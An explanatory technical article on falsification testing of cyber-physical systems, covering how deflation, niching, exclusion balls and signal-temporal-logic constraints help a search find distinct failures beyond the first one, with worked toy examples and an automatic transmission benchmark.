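# Finding Several Distinct Failures by Search After Known Failures Are Excluded

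## What a search for failures does and why it repeats itself

Falsification is a testing method in which a program searches for an input that makes a system break a requirement. Such an input is called a counterexample, or a failure. Engineers apply falsification mainly to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical object such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. The system under test is the controller or learned system whose failures they seek, and it usually runs in a simulator. The requirement is a precise statement of intended behaviour that each run either meets or breaks.

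Formal verification tries to prove that no input breaks the requirement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that it often cannot scale to large systems because it has to account for every possible run. Falsification does not attempt a proof and needs only the ability to run the system and watch the output. However, an unsuccessful search does not show that the system is free of faults, as Ramezani (2022) points out in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

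The standard search stops after finding one counterexample. Testers often want several different ones, but rerunning the same search tends to produce a near-copy of the first.

### One search, step by step

Take a car with an automatic transmission, a common test problem in the field, and the requirement that its speed stay below 120 for the first 30 seconds. Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, write this requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time:

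$$\Box_{t\in[0,30]}\; v(t) < 120$$

The box means "at every moment in this interval", and $v(t)$ is the speed. A yes or no alone would not guide a search, so a monitoring program computes a robustness value for each run, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. In this example, the value is the smallest gap between the speed and the limit.

$$\rho = 120 - \max_{0\le t\le 30} v(t)$$

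A run that peaks at 112 scores 8, and one that peaks at 123 scores −3. Longer requirements are scored by similar rules. For example, when a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its robustness value is the smaller of their two values.

Throttle and brake are curves over time, so they must be turned into a short list of numbers before the search can start. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven throttle values and three brake values at evenly spaced moments, with smooth curves drawn through them, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. The simulator runs the car with those curves, and the monitor computes $\rho$ from the speed. If $\rho$ is negative, the search stops with a counterexample. Otherwise an optimiser, a routine that looks for low values of a function, uses the scores so far to propose the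 next ten numbers, and the loop repeats.

Their version of the requirement covers 20 seconds instead of 30. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards takes the car to about 119.6 within that window, which gives a robustness value of +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, at a time the requirement does not cover. Full throttle at all seven points takes it to about 120.2 within the window, which lowers the value to −0.21 and ends the search.

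Many kinds of optimiser can perform the last step, from simulated annealing to evolutionary algorithms. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model and told it the names of the inputs. On the speed requirement, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in all ten runs, while random sampling found none in ten runs. They also inspected a reasoning trace from a smaller open model, which immediately chose full throttle and no brake.

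By the field's usual measure, this is the best possible result. ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied the benchmarks, allows each tool ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. It records how many runs find a counterexample and how many simulations they need, so a tool gets no credit for a second counterexample. If all ten runs succeed at the first attempt, they have probably found the same failure ten times.

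### A toy system with two failure regions

The repetition is easiest to see in a system small enough to work out by hand. Let the input be a single number $x$ between 0 and 10, with the robustness value

$$\rho(x) = \min\bigl(|x-2|-1,\; |x-8|-0.25\bigr).$$

This is what the "and" rule gives when the requirement is that $x$ stay at least 1 away from 2 and at least 0.25 away from 8. The system has two failure regions, which are connected sets of inputs that all fail. Region A runs from 1 to 3, and region B from 7.75 to 8.25. The value at the edges is zero, which can count as a pass or a failure.

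The lowest robustness value is −1 in A, at $x = 2$, and −0.25 in B, at $x = 8$. Since $x = 2$ is the only global minimum, an optimiser that reliably finds the global minimum returns it every time, whatever the starting point. A search that stops at the first negative value may reach B first, but the next search uses nothing from the previous one and can stop in the same region again.

Corso and colleagues prefer optimisers that can escape local minima, which are points lower than their surroundings but not the lowest overall. This is sound advice for finding one failure quickly. In the toy system, however, the second failure, B, is itself a local minimum, at $x = 8$. If the search continues past its first failure, an optimiser that is better at escaping will more reliably leave B for A.

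Sampling $x$ uniformly instead of using the optimiser helps only somewhat. A is 2 wide and B is 0.5 wide, so a quarter of all tests fail, and 80% of the failures lie in A. On average, a tester needs 20 simulations to hit B for the first time and collects four failures from A along the way, which is tolerable. If B were a hundred times narrower, the tester would need 2,000 simulations on average and would have 400 failures from A to look through before the first one from B.

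A crude downhill search from random starting points does better here than either. Searches that start below 5.375 end at 2 and those that start above it end at 8, so about 46% of them end in B. This result is partly luck, because it depends on the width of the slope around each failure region, which a tester cannot see in advance. Real robustness values can also have flat stretches with no slope to follow, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found for requirements about which gear the car is in.

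The same crowding appears in systems of realistic size. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, studied searches that minimise several scores at once and keep every input that no other input beats on every score. In one of their tests, an industrial valet parking system faced a pedestrian, and the two scores were the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed at the closest point. When plotted by those scores, the failures fill an area, but the unbeaten inputs form only a thin curve. A successful search therefore converges on the curve and leaves most of the area untested.

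They checked this argument by running tests over a fine grid, recording which ones failed, and measuring the distance from each failure to the nearest one a search had found. NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, covered the failures no better than random sampling on the parking system and worse on a classifier of handwritten digits. Adding diversity mechanisms narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average, but random sampling still covered the failures at least as well.

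More accurate guidance can make the failures a search finds less varied. *DreamTest* (2026) used surrogates, learned models that predict a test's outcome without running it, to guide tests of an agent that drives a simulated car. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates its best inputs, found 3.8 new failures per run in only 1.1 clusters of similar behaviour. Simply ranking candidates with the same surrogates found 12.2 failures in 4.8 clusters. With less accurate surrogates, the genetic algorithm covered more clusters, apparently because their noisy scores let it move away from inputs where every small mutation reproduced the same crash.

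### Why one counterexample is not enough

A failing input has many features, and one run does not show which of them matter. A second failing input that lacks some of those features shows that they are not necessary for failure, so Peltomäki and Porres expect several different violations to help developers find the root cause faster. Near-copies help little with this. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes two failing scenes that differ only by a slight turn of a piece of luggage. Comparing them shows only that the failure does not depend on the luggage's exact angle.

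Some counterexamples are also more informative to a designer than others. In *Extracting Counterexamples Induced by Safety Violation in Linear Hybrid Systems*, Goyal and Duggirala single out the run that goes deepest into the unsafe states, the run that stays there longest, and the "robust" run, whose starting point can shift by some distance in any direction and still allow a failure. These can be three different runs for a controller that overshoots its target. Goyal and Duggirala used the deepest and longest counterexamples to compare two cruise controllers that were both unsafe, which they could not have done with a single arbitrary failure.

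Checking a repair also requires more than one failure. Suppose an engineer changes the toy system so that $x = 2$ passes. Running $x = 2$ again confirms only that this input passes, and 1.5 and 2.6 may still fail. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes a known driving failure and generates variants of it, with different weather or vehicle positions, while trying to keep the conflict that caused the crash. Running the variants tests whether the same conflict still causes failures after the software changes. This need for many inputs with the same cause conflicts with the search for unknown faults, which looks for a new cause each time.

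A count of failures is a poor guide to when to stop testing, because a test generator that outputs the same failing input every time has a perfect failure rate. Engineers call this mode collapse, the tendency of a search or generator to return only one kind of failure. Corso and colleagues describe measures of coverage instead, including dispersion, which is the largest distance from any point in the input space to its nearest test. If a thousand tests of the toy system all lie between 1 and 3, the dispersion is at least 7, because $x = 10$ is at least 7 away from every test. Twenty-one evenly spaced tests reduce it to 0.25, and one of them is at $x = 8$. But the same spacing along each of the ten throttle and brake values would take $21^{10}$ tests, about 17 trillion.

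### Different input, different behaviour, different cause

Whether two failures count as distinct depends on what the tester compares.

Comparing inputs takes the least computation, because it doesn't require running the system. Peltomäki and Porres give the example of roads with different shapes for a self-driving car. A difference in inputs is also the weakest kind, because region A of the toy system contains any number of different inputs, such as 1.9 and 2.1.

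Comparing behaviour means looking at what the system did during the run, for instance how the car steered. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two driving controllers on a simulated highway. They translated every crash into a sequence of events, such as cutting in and braking, and grouped crashes with similar sequences. This reduced roughly 200 unique failures per controller to about 12 patterns. A coarser list of events would presumably have given fewer patterns, but the size of the reduction shows how much counting different inputs can overstate what a tester has learned.

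Engineers usually care most about a failure's cause, which is also the hardest thing to establish. Cao and colleagues stress that two collisions can come from quite different interactions between vehicles, so a matching outcome is weak evidence of a shared cause. They wrote down a suspected cause for each known failure, had language models generate variants to fit it, and reviewed the resulting runs by hand. Compared with prompting the models directly, this raised the share of variants that clearly kept the cause by 6.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). Deciding whether two failures share a cause therefore remains partly a matter of judgement, even with execution logs and human reviewers.

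Failures that differ in one of these three ways may not differ in the others. A and B are far apart as inputs, but the formula does not show whether one bug causes both or each has its own. A failure mode, meaning a group of failures with the same behaviour or cause, may span several failure regions, so it helps to keep the two terms separate.

### Five ways to set known failures aside

To stop a search from repeating itself, a tester usually has to define an exclusion region, the set of inputs or behaviours that the search may no longer return because they count as known. An objective transformation changes the function that the optimiser minimises so that the search is no longer drawn to known failures. Deflation, a numerical method, changes the function so that the search is driven away from them. A tester can also leave the function as it is and forbid the part of the input space where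 the known failures lie. A softer rule rewards distance from earlier failures without ruling anything out. Generative models can in principle do without exclusion by learning to sample the whole set of failures. An engineer can also repair the system so that the known failures stop occurring, and then search again. All of these approaches are simplest when the same input always gives the same result, which random seeds in a simulator can prevent.

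## Changing the objective so that a found failure repels the search

Numerical analysts developed deflation to keep equation solvers from finding the same solution repeatedly. A root of a function is an input at which the function equals zero. Newton's method, the standard routine for finding roots, returns the same root every time it starts from the same point. Deflation changes the function after each success so that the known root is no longer a root and the others stay where they were. Applying deflation to failures takes some care, because the objective is negative at a failure rather than zero, and a failure usually has other failures all around it.

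### Removing a known root

The simplest version divides the function by a factor for each root already found. For example, $f(x) = x^2 - 4x + 3 = (x-1)(x-3)$ has roots at 1 and 3. Newton's method repeatedly moves from the current point to where the tangent there crosses zero. Starting at 0, it moves to 0.75, then to 0.975, and converges to 1. Dividing $f$ by $x-1$ leaves $x-3$, so the next search can only find 3. Wilkinson showed in 1963 that roots computed this way could be inaccurate unless the search found them in ascending order of size, as *Deflation Techniques for Finding Multiple Local Minima* (Bloor Riley, Webb and Baker, 2024) recounts.

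A system of equations $F(x)=0$ with many unknowns has no such factor to divide by. Deflation multiplies the system by a number that grows without limit near the known root $x_1$:

$$M(x;x_1) = \frac{1}{\lVert x-x_1\rVert^{p}} + s$$

Here $\lVert x-x_1\rVert$ is the distance from $x$ to the known root, the power $p$ sets how sharply $M$ rises near that root, and the shift $s$ is the value $M$ approaches far from it. Near $x_1$, $F$ shrinks towards zero while $M$ grows, and if $p$ is large enough, $MF$ stays away from zero. Everywhere else $M$ is finite and positive, so $MF$ is zero exactly where $F$ is.

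Brown and Gearhart published the first version for systems in 1971, but it had no shift and was often unstable. Without a shift, $M$ approaches zero far from the known root and distorts the problem even where there is nothing to avoid. Farrell and colleagues added the shift in 2015. With $s=1$, the deflated problem is almost the same as the original far from the known root.

For Newton's method, deflation only rescales each step:

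$$\text{new step} = \frac{\text{old step}}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{\nabla M\cdot \text{old step}}{M}$$

$\nabla M$ is the slope of $M$. In the example, with $p=2$ and $s=1$, both $M$ and its slope equal 2 at the starting point 0. The old step is 0.75, so $\beta$ is 0.25 and the new step is 3, which takes the search past the known root and exactly onto the other one. The exact hit is a coincidence of these numbers, but in general deflation lengthens a step that climbs $M$ gently and reverses one that climbs it steeply, because $\beta$ is then negative. Steps that lead away from the known root become shorter, though only slightly when the search is far from that root.

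### The sign problem

A falsifier looks for low values of the robustness $\rho$ instead of zeros. Minimising $\rho M$, the obvious adaptation, draws the search back to every known counterexample, because $\rho$ is negative there and $M$ is positive and becomes very large nearby. In the toy system, suppose the first search has returned $x=2$, the centre of the wide failure region A, where $\rho=-1$. With $p=2$ and $s=1$, the product at $x=2.1$ is $-0.9 \times 101$, or about −91, and it falls without limit as $x$ approaches 2.

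The remedy is to add a constant before multiplying, so that the value at the known failure becomes positive:

$$J(x) = \bigl(\rho(x)+1.5\bigr)\,M(x;2)$$

At $x=2.1$ this gives $0.6\times 101$, or about 61, and the value rises without limit as $x$ approaches 2. At $x=8$, the centre of the narrow region B, it gives $1.25\times(1+\tfrac{1}{36})$, or about 1.28. That is the lowest value between 0 and 10, so an optimiser that finds global minima now returns B.

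The constant has to exceed the depth of the deepest failure found so far, but it need not exceed the depth of failures still undiscovered. An undiscovered failure with a robustness value of −3 would make $J$ negative and attract the search more strongly, although the tester would have to raise the constant above 3 before deflating that failure too. Choosing a very large constant to be safe causes a different problem. With 150 in place of 1.5, the slope of $M$ outweighs the differences in $\rho$, so the search mainly moves away from $x=2$, and the lowest value of $J$ shifts to about $x=8.65$, where the system passes.

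Even with the constant at 1.5, $J$ has two local minima that correspond to nothing in the original system. They lie at about 0.68 and 3.32, just outside A, where the pull towards the failure balances the push away from it. Both are passing inputs, with a robustness value of about 0.32. A simple downhill search that starts below 5.375 ends at one of them. Multiplying by $M$ preserves a function's zeros, which is all that root finding requires, but not its minima. A tester can still recognise a false minimum at once, because the falsifier computes $\rho$ for every run.

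Bloor Riley and colleagues encountered the same difficulty in least-squares problems, which minimise half the sum of several squared errors. They developed "good" and "bad" deflated forms of the Gauss–Newton method, a relative of Newton's method. The bad method multiplies the errors by $M$ and therefore minimises $M^2$ times the original function, whose minima are generally elsewhere. The good method keeps the original function and changes only the length and direction of the steps. Both switch to ordinary steps when a step does not increase $M$ by more than a small threshold. With the threshold at zero, the bad method converged to points that were not minima of the original function, but a positive threshold prevented this.

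The main test function has two inputs, 42 local minima and 143 stationary points (points where the slope is zero, including minima, peaks and saddles). The established approach, which applies deflated Newton steps to the slope, needed 143 deflations to find every minimum because it also found the peaks and saddles. Both Gauss–Newton variants needed 42. MATLAB's MultiStart, which runs an ordinary optimiser from many starting points, found a handful of the minima from 10,000 starts when the inputs had no bounds. Inside a square of side 20, it found all 42 from 300 starts, although it still used many more function evaluations than the new methods. Falsification nearly always has bounds on the inputs, so the bounded comparison is the relevant one, and deflation has a smaller advantage there.

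Deflating the slope has also worked on large engineering problems. *Computing multiple solutions of topology optimization problems* (Papadopoulos, Farrell and Surowiec, 2020) looked for pipe layouts that waste little energy as fluid flows around five small holes, and found 42 stationary points of that problem. But such methods need derivatives, and a simulator typically returns only a score. Solving for zero slope would also miss both failures in the toy system, because its robustness value has V-shaped minima, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1 without ever being zero. No published study appears to apply deflation to testing a controller, and how well it would work there is an open question.

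### Older ways to reshape the objective

Sequential niching avoids the sign problem by negating the function. *A Sequential Niche Technique for Multimodal Function Optimization* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993) presents the method for genetic algorithms, which maximize a score called fitness. After each run, the method multiplies the fitness by a derating function, which lowers it around the solution just found, and starts again. If a tester uses $-\rho$ as the fitness, failures have positive fitness, and a factor between 0 and 1 makes them less attractive. Passing inputs have negative fitness, which the same factor can raise towards zero but never above it.

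The search result in the toy system depends on the radius of the derating function. Suppose the factor rises linearly from 0 at $x=2$ to 1 at the radius. With a radius of 2, the best fitness left in A is 0.125 and B keeps its 0.25, so the search finds B. With a radius of 0.5, the fitness at 1.5 and 2.5 is still 0.5, so the search returns to A. These two points are also false peaks, which the original function does not have. Zhang and colleagues (2006) call the radius the most important parameter of niching methods and note that choosing it requires some prior knowledge of the problem. Naicker (2007), in *Derating NichePSO*, built a hybrid method partly to remove the original technique's inaccuracy.

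After finding a minimum, tunnelling solves an equation for another input with the same value and continues downhill from there. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a version in which deflation stops the equation solver from returning the input it started from. Tunnelling can miss failures that a tester wants to find, because it looks only for inputs at the level of the minimum already found. In the toy system, no input other than $x=2$ has a robustness value as low as −1, so a search that has found A has no other input to continue from. Solving for a value just below zero, such as −0.01, could lead to B, but it could also return 1.01 or 2.99, which both lie in A.

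A filled function turns the valley around a known minimum into a hill. *The Theory of Filled Function Method for Finding Global Minimizers* (1987) uses this form, where $F$ is the function to minimise and $a$ and $q$ are constants:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{a+F(x)}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_1\rVert^2}{q^2}\right)$$

Both factors are largest at the known minimum $x_1$, provided that $a+F(x_1)$ is positive, the same sign condition as before. The search moves downhill on $P$ to a low point or a saddle, then minimises $F$ from there. The paper proves that this leads to a lower minimum than $x_1$ if $q^2/(a+F(x_1))$ is small enough. A later paper, *A filled function method for finding a global minimizer of a function* (1990), reports that the method beat tunnelling in most cases on examples with 1 to 10 variables.

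Tunnelling and filled functions are both designed to find a global minimum, not a shallower failure such as B. The 1987 proof therefore does not guarantee that the search will find another failure if it finds the deepest one first.

### Deflation as a forbidden ball

The sign problem disappears if $M$ never touches the objective. Tarek and Huang (2022), in *Simplifying deflation for non-convex optimization*, leave the function as it is and add a constraint that $M$ must not exceed a chosen bound $r$. Rearranging the constraint shows what it does:

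$$\frac{1}{\lVert x-x_1\rVert^{p}} + s \le r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lVert x-x_1\rVert \ge (r-s)^{-1/p}$$

This holds for any $r$ larger than $s$. The search may go anywhere except inside a ball around the known solution, and the three settings affect only the ball's radius. Deflation is therefore equivalent to an exclusion region, as Tarek and Huang point out, so the tester can check the distance to the known solution before running the simulator.

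Because the constraint does not depend on a particular optimiser, Tarek and Huang could use existing software. In one test they looked for stiff beam designs with 4,800 variables. Twenty deflated searches from the same starting design produced visually different, near-optimal beams. Each took 122 seconds on average, compared with 121 for the ordinary search. They also approximated a probability distribution by a mixture of bell curves, again from one starting point. The results were almost perfect for targets with two, four and six components, but deflation alone failed with eight.

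Tarek and Huang also list several limits. The repulsion may be too weak, so that the search still slowly approaches the known solution. Rounding can hide this, because $M$ comes out as a large finite number where it should be infinite. Deflation guarantees that a new solution will be different if the search converges, but not that it will converge. It also tends to push the search away from other solutions close to the known one. Tarek and Huang note that this can be an advantage because it makes the results more diverse, but a tester could miss a distinct fault near a known one. The user also has to choose the power and the other settings, and the forbidden ball makes the optimisation harder for methods that cannot easily handle such constraints.

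One version of their method sets the bound to a large constant, which is a poor choice for a falsifier. With $p=2$, $s=1$ and $r=100$, the ball has a radius of only 0.1. A search of the toy system would then return 1.9 or 2.1, at the edge of the ball, with a robustness of −0.9. Tarek and Huang treat a result on the edge as a sign that deflation has failed. They prove that, under standard conditions, a result strictly outside the ball is a stationary point of the original problem and differs from the known one. This gives the tester an easy check, but it can mislead in a search for failures.

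### How large the ball should be

In the toy system, a ball of radius $R$ around $x=2$ leaves A with a lowest robustness value of $R-1$, at the ball's edge. B's lowest value is −0.25, so the global minimum moves to B only if $R$ is greater than 0.75. A search that stops at the first negative value needs a radius of at least 1, because a smaller ball leaves a strip of failures uncovered on each side.

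The ball can also be too large. It begins to cut into B at a radius of 5.75 and covers it completely from 6.25 up. At a radius of 6.1, the only failures left are between 8.1 and 8.25, and the lowest value among them is on the ball's edge, so the edge check would reject a new failure as a duplicate. The values of Tarek and Huang's bound that lead a global search to B, with $p=2$ and $s=1$, lie between about 1.03 and 2.78, but it is easier to choose the radius directly.

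This range assumes that the first search found the centre of A. A falsifier that stops at its first failure might instead return 2.9, where the robustness value is only −0.1. A ball of radius 0.8 around 2.9 covers only 2.1 to 3.7, so the next search returns $x=2$. That point is away from the ball's edge, so it passes the check even though it belongs to the same failure region. A ball around 2.9 needs a radius greater than 1.65 to send a global search to B, and 1.9 to cover all of A. The shifted objective has the same weakness. With $M$ centred on 2.9, the objective is about 1.12 at $x=2$ and 1.30 at $x=8$, so the search returns to A.

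Deflation was designed for isolated points, such as the roots of an equation. A failure is usually a region, and the point that a search returns depends on where the optimiser happened to stop. The tester therefore has to exclude all of the region, or enough of it that the rest no longer attracts the search. Continuing downhill from 2.9 to 2 before placing the ball gives a better centre but takes more simulations. The tester could also find the width of A by stepping outwards until the system passes. With ten inputs, this takes at least twenty lines of tests, two for each input, and still doesn't measure the width along the diagonals.

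Tarek and Huang offer a variant of $M$ that accepts the need for a region:

$$M(x;x_1) = \max\bigl(\lVert x-x_1\rVert - R,\; 0\bigr)^{-p}$$

This method treats everything within $R$ of the known solution as the same solution. It was used for the beams, with $R = 20$, because many beam designs differ numerically but look identical.

A ball may still be the wrong shape. If the last of the car's seven throttle values hardly affects its speed before the deadline, the failures will span that input's whole range but may occupy only a narrow range of the earlier ones. A ball large enough to cover them all would also cover many passing inputs and perhaps other failures. Tarek and Huang allow different weights for different inputs, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid, and a low weight on the last throttle value would help here. But choosing that weight requires the tester to know which inputs matter,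 which is already a good part of the diagnosis.

The size of a ball is also hard to judge intuitively in ten dimensions. If each input runs from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.5 in the middle touches every face of the input space but fills only about 0.25% of its volume. Excluding a ball with a large radius can therefore remove very little of the space, though the part it removes may be the part that matters.

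### When the list of known solutions grows

The most recent application, *Deflation Techniques for Stellarator Equilibrium and Optimization* (Panici, Jang and colleagues, 2026), applies deflation many times in a row to stellarators, fusion devices that hold hot plasma in place with twisted magnetic fields. The design problem has many local minima, and ordinary searches often return the same or very similar designs.

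They first looked for equilibria, states in which the magnetic forces balance the pressure of the plasma. Using $M$ as a multiplier, they found 25 distinct equilibria that agreed near the centre of the plasma and differed further out. After each deflated search, they ran an ordinary search from the result to make sure that they had a solution of the original problem and not a minimum that deflation had created. The shift had to be large (they used 500), because the deflation term otherwise dominated and produced badly distorted shapes. If the shift was too large, however, the deflated search barely moved and the ordinary search returned to the known equilibrium. In the toy system, an ordinary downhill search from the false minimum at 3.32 would likewise return to 2.

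Bloor Riley and colleagues, by contrast, noticed no meaningful difference between the deflation operators they tried. The nature of the problems may partly explain this. Another likely reason is that their algorithms take ordinary steps near a new minimum, whereas Panici and colleagues built the repulsion into the function. Panici and colleagues expect the Gauss–Newton approach to be more robust and plan to adopt it.

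To design whole devices, they switched to Tarek and Huang's constraint. After 30 deflated searches from a plain ring-shaped start, 24 designs met their requirements. They then designed magnetic coils, using one ordinary search and five deflated ones. The first deflated search gave the best coils, with a magnetic field error about a third lower than the ordinary search's. A tester would benefit in a similar way if excluding the first failure led to a more severe one.

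Some of the 24 designs were near-copies of each other. Panici and colleagues attribute this partly to how they combined the operators for several known solutions, which was to multiply them together, as is usual in root finding, with a shift of zero. When a candidate is close to an older solution but far from a newer one, the small factor from the newer solution can then cancel the large factor from the older one. In the toy system with $p=2$, $s=0$ and $r=1$, the ball around $x=2$ has a radius of 1 and just covers A. Once the search has found B and the tester adds $x=8$ to the product, that radius shrinks to about 0.17. The input 2.2 is allowed again, with a robustness value of −0.8, and the third search returns to A.

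Adding the operators instead of multiplying them prevents this, because a new term can only increase the sum. Panici and colleagues used the sum for the coils. A product with a shift of at least 1 would also work, since no factor could then be less than 1. A tester who keeps a list of separate balls does not have this problem.

The other near-copies arose because different coefficients can describe the same design. Rotating a stellarator by a certain angle changes its coefficients but not the device, and the search returned one design in both forms. The reverse happened with the coils. One set broke the deflation constraint because its coefficients were too close to those of earlier sets, yet it looked the most different of the six. It also had by far the largest field error.

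Distance between coefficients was therefore a poor measure of whether two designs were really different, and distance between test inputs can be just as poor. A lane-keeping controller may fail for the same reason on a road and on its mirror image, even though the two roads are far apart as lists of numbers. Panici and colleagues suggest adding the rotated copy of each solution to the list of known ones, and a tester could likewise add the mirrored road. This works only for symmetries someone has thought of in advance. Panici and colleagues also suggest measuring distance on a few physical properties of the finished device. The equivalent for a tester is to exclude known failures by how the system behaved instead of by the test input.

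## Forbidding part of the input space: an automatic transmission model

A ball is only one possible shape for an exclusion region. Testers already write requirements in signal temporal logic, and they can use the same notation to describe inputs or behaviours that a search must avoid. Most of the work discussed here tested such conditions on the automatic transmission model, the car from the speed-limit example. The model has two inputs, a throttle between 0 and 100 and a brake between 0 and 325. Its outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear. Some requirements connect the outputs. For instance, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for the whole 30-second run, the car's speed must stay below 65 for the first 20 seconds.

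The input ranges allow a search to press both pedals to the floor at once. Drivers seldom do this, so a counterexample that depends on it may be useless. In *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020) therefore added conditions on the inputs, such as never using both pedals at the same time. They wanted realistic counterexamples rather than new ones, but their search, like one that excludes known failures, has to break the requirement while meeting a condition.

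### How a condition enters the search

The simplest method discards every input that breaks the condition. Zhang and colleagues note that this can work well when the allowed inputs form a convex set, meaning a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Cutting a known failure region out of the middle of the input space leaves a hole, so the remaining set is not convex. Zhang and colleagues developed three methods that penalise inputs that break the condition instead of discarding them.

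Constraint embedding changes the requirement to "if the input meets the condition, the system behaves as intended". Let $\rho$ be the robustness value of the original requirement and $c$ that of the condition, which is positive when the input meets it. The search then minimises

$$J = \max(-c,\; \rho).$$

The score is negative only if both parts are negative, so any input with a negative score meets the condition and breaks the requirement.

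The lexicographic method gives the condition strict priority over the requirement:

$$C = B\,\lceil (B-1)\,v \rceil + (B-1)\,r$$

Here $v$ measures how badly the input breaks the condition, from 0 (not at all) to 1, and $r$ is the robustness value on the same scale, with 0 for a broken requirement. The brackets round up to a whole number. With $B=10$, which Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, even a tiny violation of the condition adds at least 10, while $r$ adds at most 9. Any input that meets the condition therefore scores better than any input that breaks it. To set the two scales, Zhang and colleagues took a small sample of inputs and multiplied the largest values they saw by 1.5. If a later robustness value is much larger than this estimate, $r$ exceeds 1, and an input that breaks the condition can score better than one that meets it.

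Checking a condition on the inputs requires no simulation, so when an input breaks the condition, the third method drops the second term and skips the simulator. This saves time but gives the search no information about how the system would have behaved.

Zhang and colleagues first ran Breach, a widely used falsification tool, without any condition. They tried 13 requirements on the transmission model, with 30 runs each and a limit of ten minutes per run. Breach found a counterexample in 264 of the 390 runs, but only three met the condition of never using both pedals. At that rate, a tester who reran the ordinary search and discarded unrealistic results would need about 130 runs to find each realistic counterexample. With the condition built into the search, embedding succeeded in 129 runs, the lexicographic method in 84 and the version that skips simulations in 71.

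The order reversed under a milder condition, which required one pedal always to be pressed more than three times as far as the other (in the model's units). Embedding succeeded in 103 runs, compared with 152 for the lexicographic method and 151 for the version that skips simulations. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the best method depends on how the allowed inputs overlap with the failing ones, but left this for later work. The table gives some individual results, each out of 30 runs.

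| Requirement | Condition on the inputs | Ordinary search, condition met by chance | Embedding | Lexicographic | Lexicographic, skipping simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | Never both pedals | 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Speed stays below 120 | Throttle above 70 must be below 10 six seconds later | 0 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Speed does not stay between 50 and 60 from second 10 to second 30 | One pedal more than three times the other | 1 | 9 | 28 | 26 |
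| If speed reaches 100 in the first 29 seconds, it stays above 70 in the last second | Never both pedals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is in effect an exclusion experiment. The easiest way to pass 120 is to hold full throttle, which this condition forbids. Any remaining counterexample has to reach 120 with the throttle at 70 or less, or in bursts shorter than six seconds. The ordinary search broke the requirement in all 30 runs, in 27 seconds on average, but never in an allowed way. The three methods found an allowed counterexample in about half the runs, and their successful runs took more than five minutes on average. A second way of breaking a requirement can thus be much harder to find than the first, even when the search excludes the first.

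### Writing "not the known failure" as a condition

Suppose a tester wants to exclude the failure in which the driver holds full throttle throughout. One possible condition is

$$\Diamond_{[0,30]}\; \text{throttle}(t) < 90,$$

where the diamond means "at some moment in this interval". The robustness value of this condition is 90 minus the lowest throttle in the run, so the embedded score is the larger of $\rho$ and the lowest throttle minus 90. But the search can satisfy the condition by letting the throttle dip to 89 for an instant, and the car will almost certainly still pass 120. The rule about releasing the throttle within six seconds excludes far more, because it describes a way of driving instead of one particular input.

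In the toy system, the condition that $x$ be more than $R$ away from the known failure at 2 gives

$$J(x) = \max\bigl(R-|x-2|,\; \rho(x)\bigr).$$

With $R=1$, the score in the wide failure region A rises to a peak of 1. Only the narrow region B still has negative scores, and its minimum is still −0.25 at $x=8$. Unlike the shifted objective in deflation, this score needs no added constant, because taking a maximum does not turn a negative $\rho$ into an attraction. The score has false minima at $x=1$ and $x=3$, but its value there is zero, so neither can be mistaken for a counterexample.

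If the radius is too small, embedding also raises the scores in part of the remaining strip of failures. With $R=0.8$, inputs just outside the excluded interval have a robustness value of about −0.2, but their embedded score is close to zero because they only just meet the condition. The lowest score left in A is −0.1, at 1.1 and 2.9. A search for the global minimum therefore goes to B once $R$ exceeds 0.5, whereas with a hard ball $R$ must exceed 0.75.

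The same formula works for conditions on behaviour, such as "the car does not pass 120 in third gear", because signal temporal logic can refer to outputs as well as inputs. With such a condition, the tester has to simulate every candidate to find out whether it is excluded, so the third method saves no simulations.

### When one quantity hides another

The embedded score compares numbers that may have different units. Suppose the requirement is that the engine stay below 4,770 rpm, and the tester excludes inputs with an average throttle above 80. The exclusion term is then at most 20, while the distance from the rpm limit is often hundreds or thousands. Since the score is the larger of the two, the exclusion has no effect on it until the engine comes within 20 rpm of the limit. By then the search has probably increased the throttle to raise the engine speed and entered the excluded region.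 It can get stuck there, at a passing input where the two terms are equal.

Multiplying the exclusion term by 1,000 largely prevents this. The sign of the term stays the same, so the same inputs count as new counterexamples. The exclusion hides the requirement instead, but mainly inside the excluded region, where the tester does not want more failures. Scaling up a condition that few inputs meet, such as never using both pedals, is worse because the condition then hides the requirement across most of the input space. The base $B$ of the lexicographic method has a similar effect. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, raising it from 10 to 1,000 reduced successful runs from 15 to 6 out of 30.

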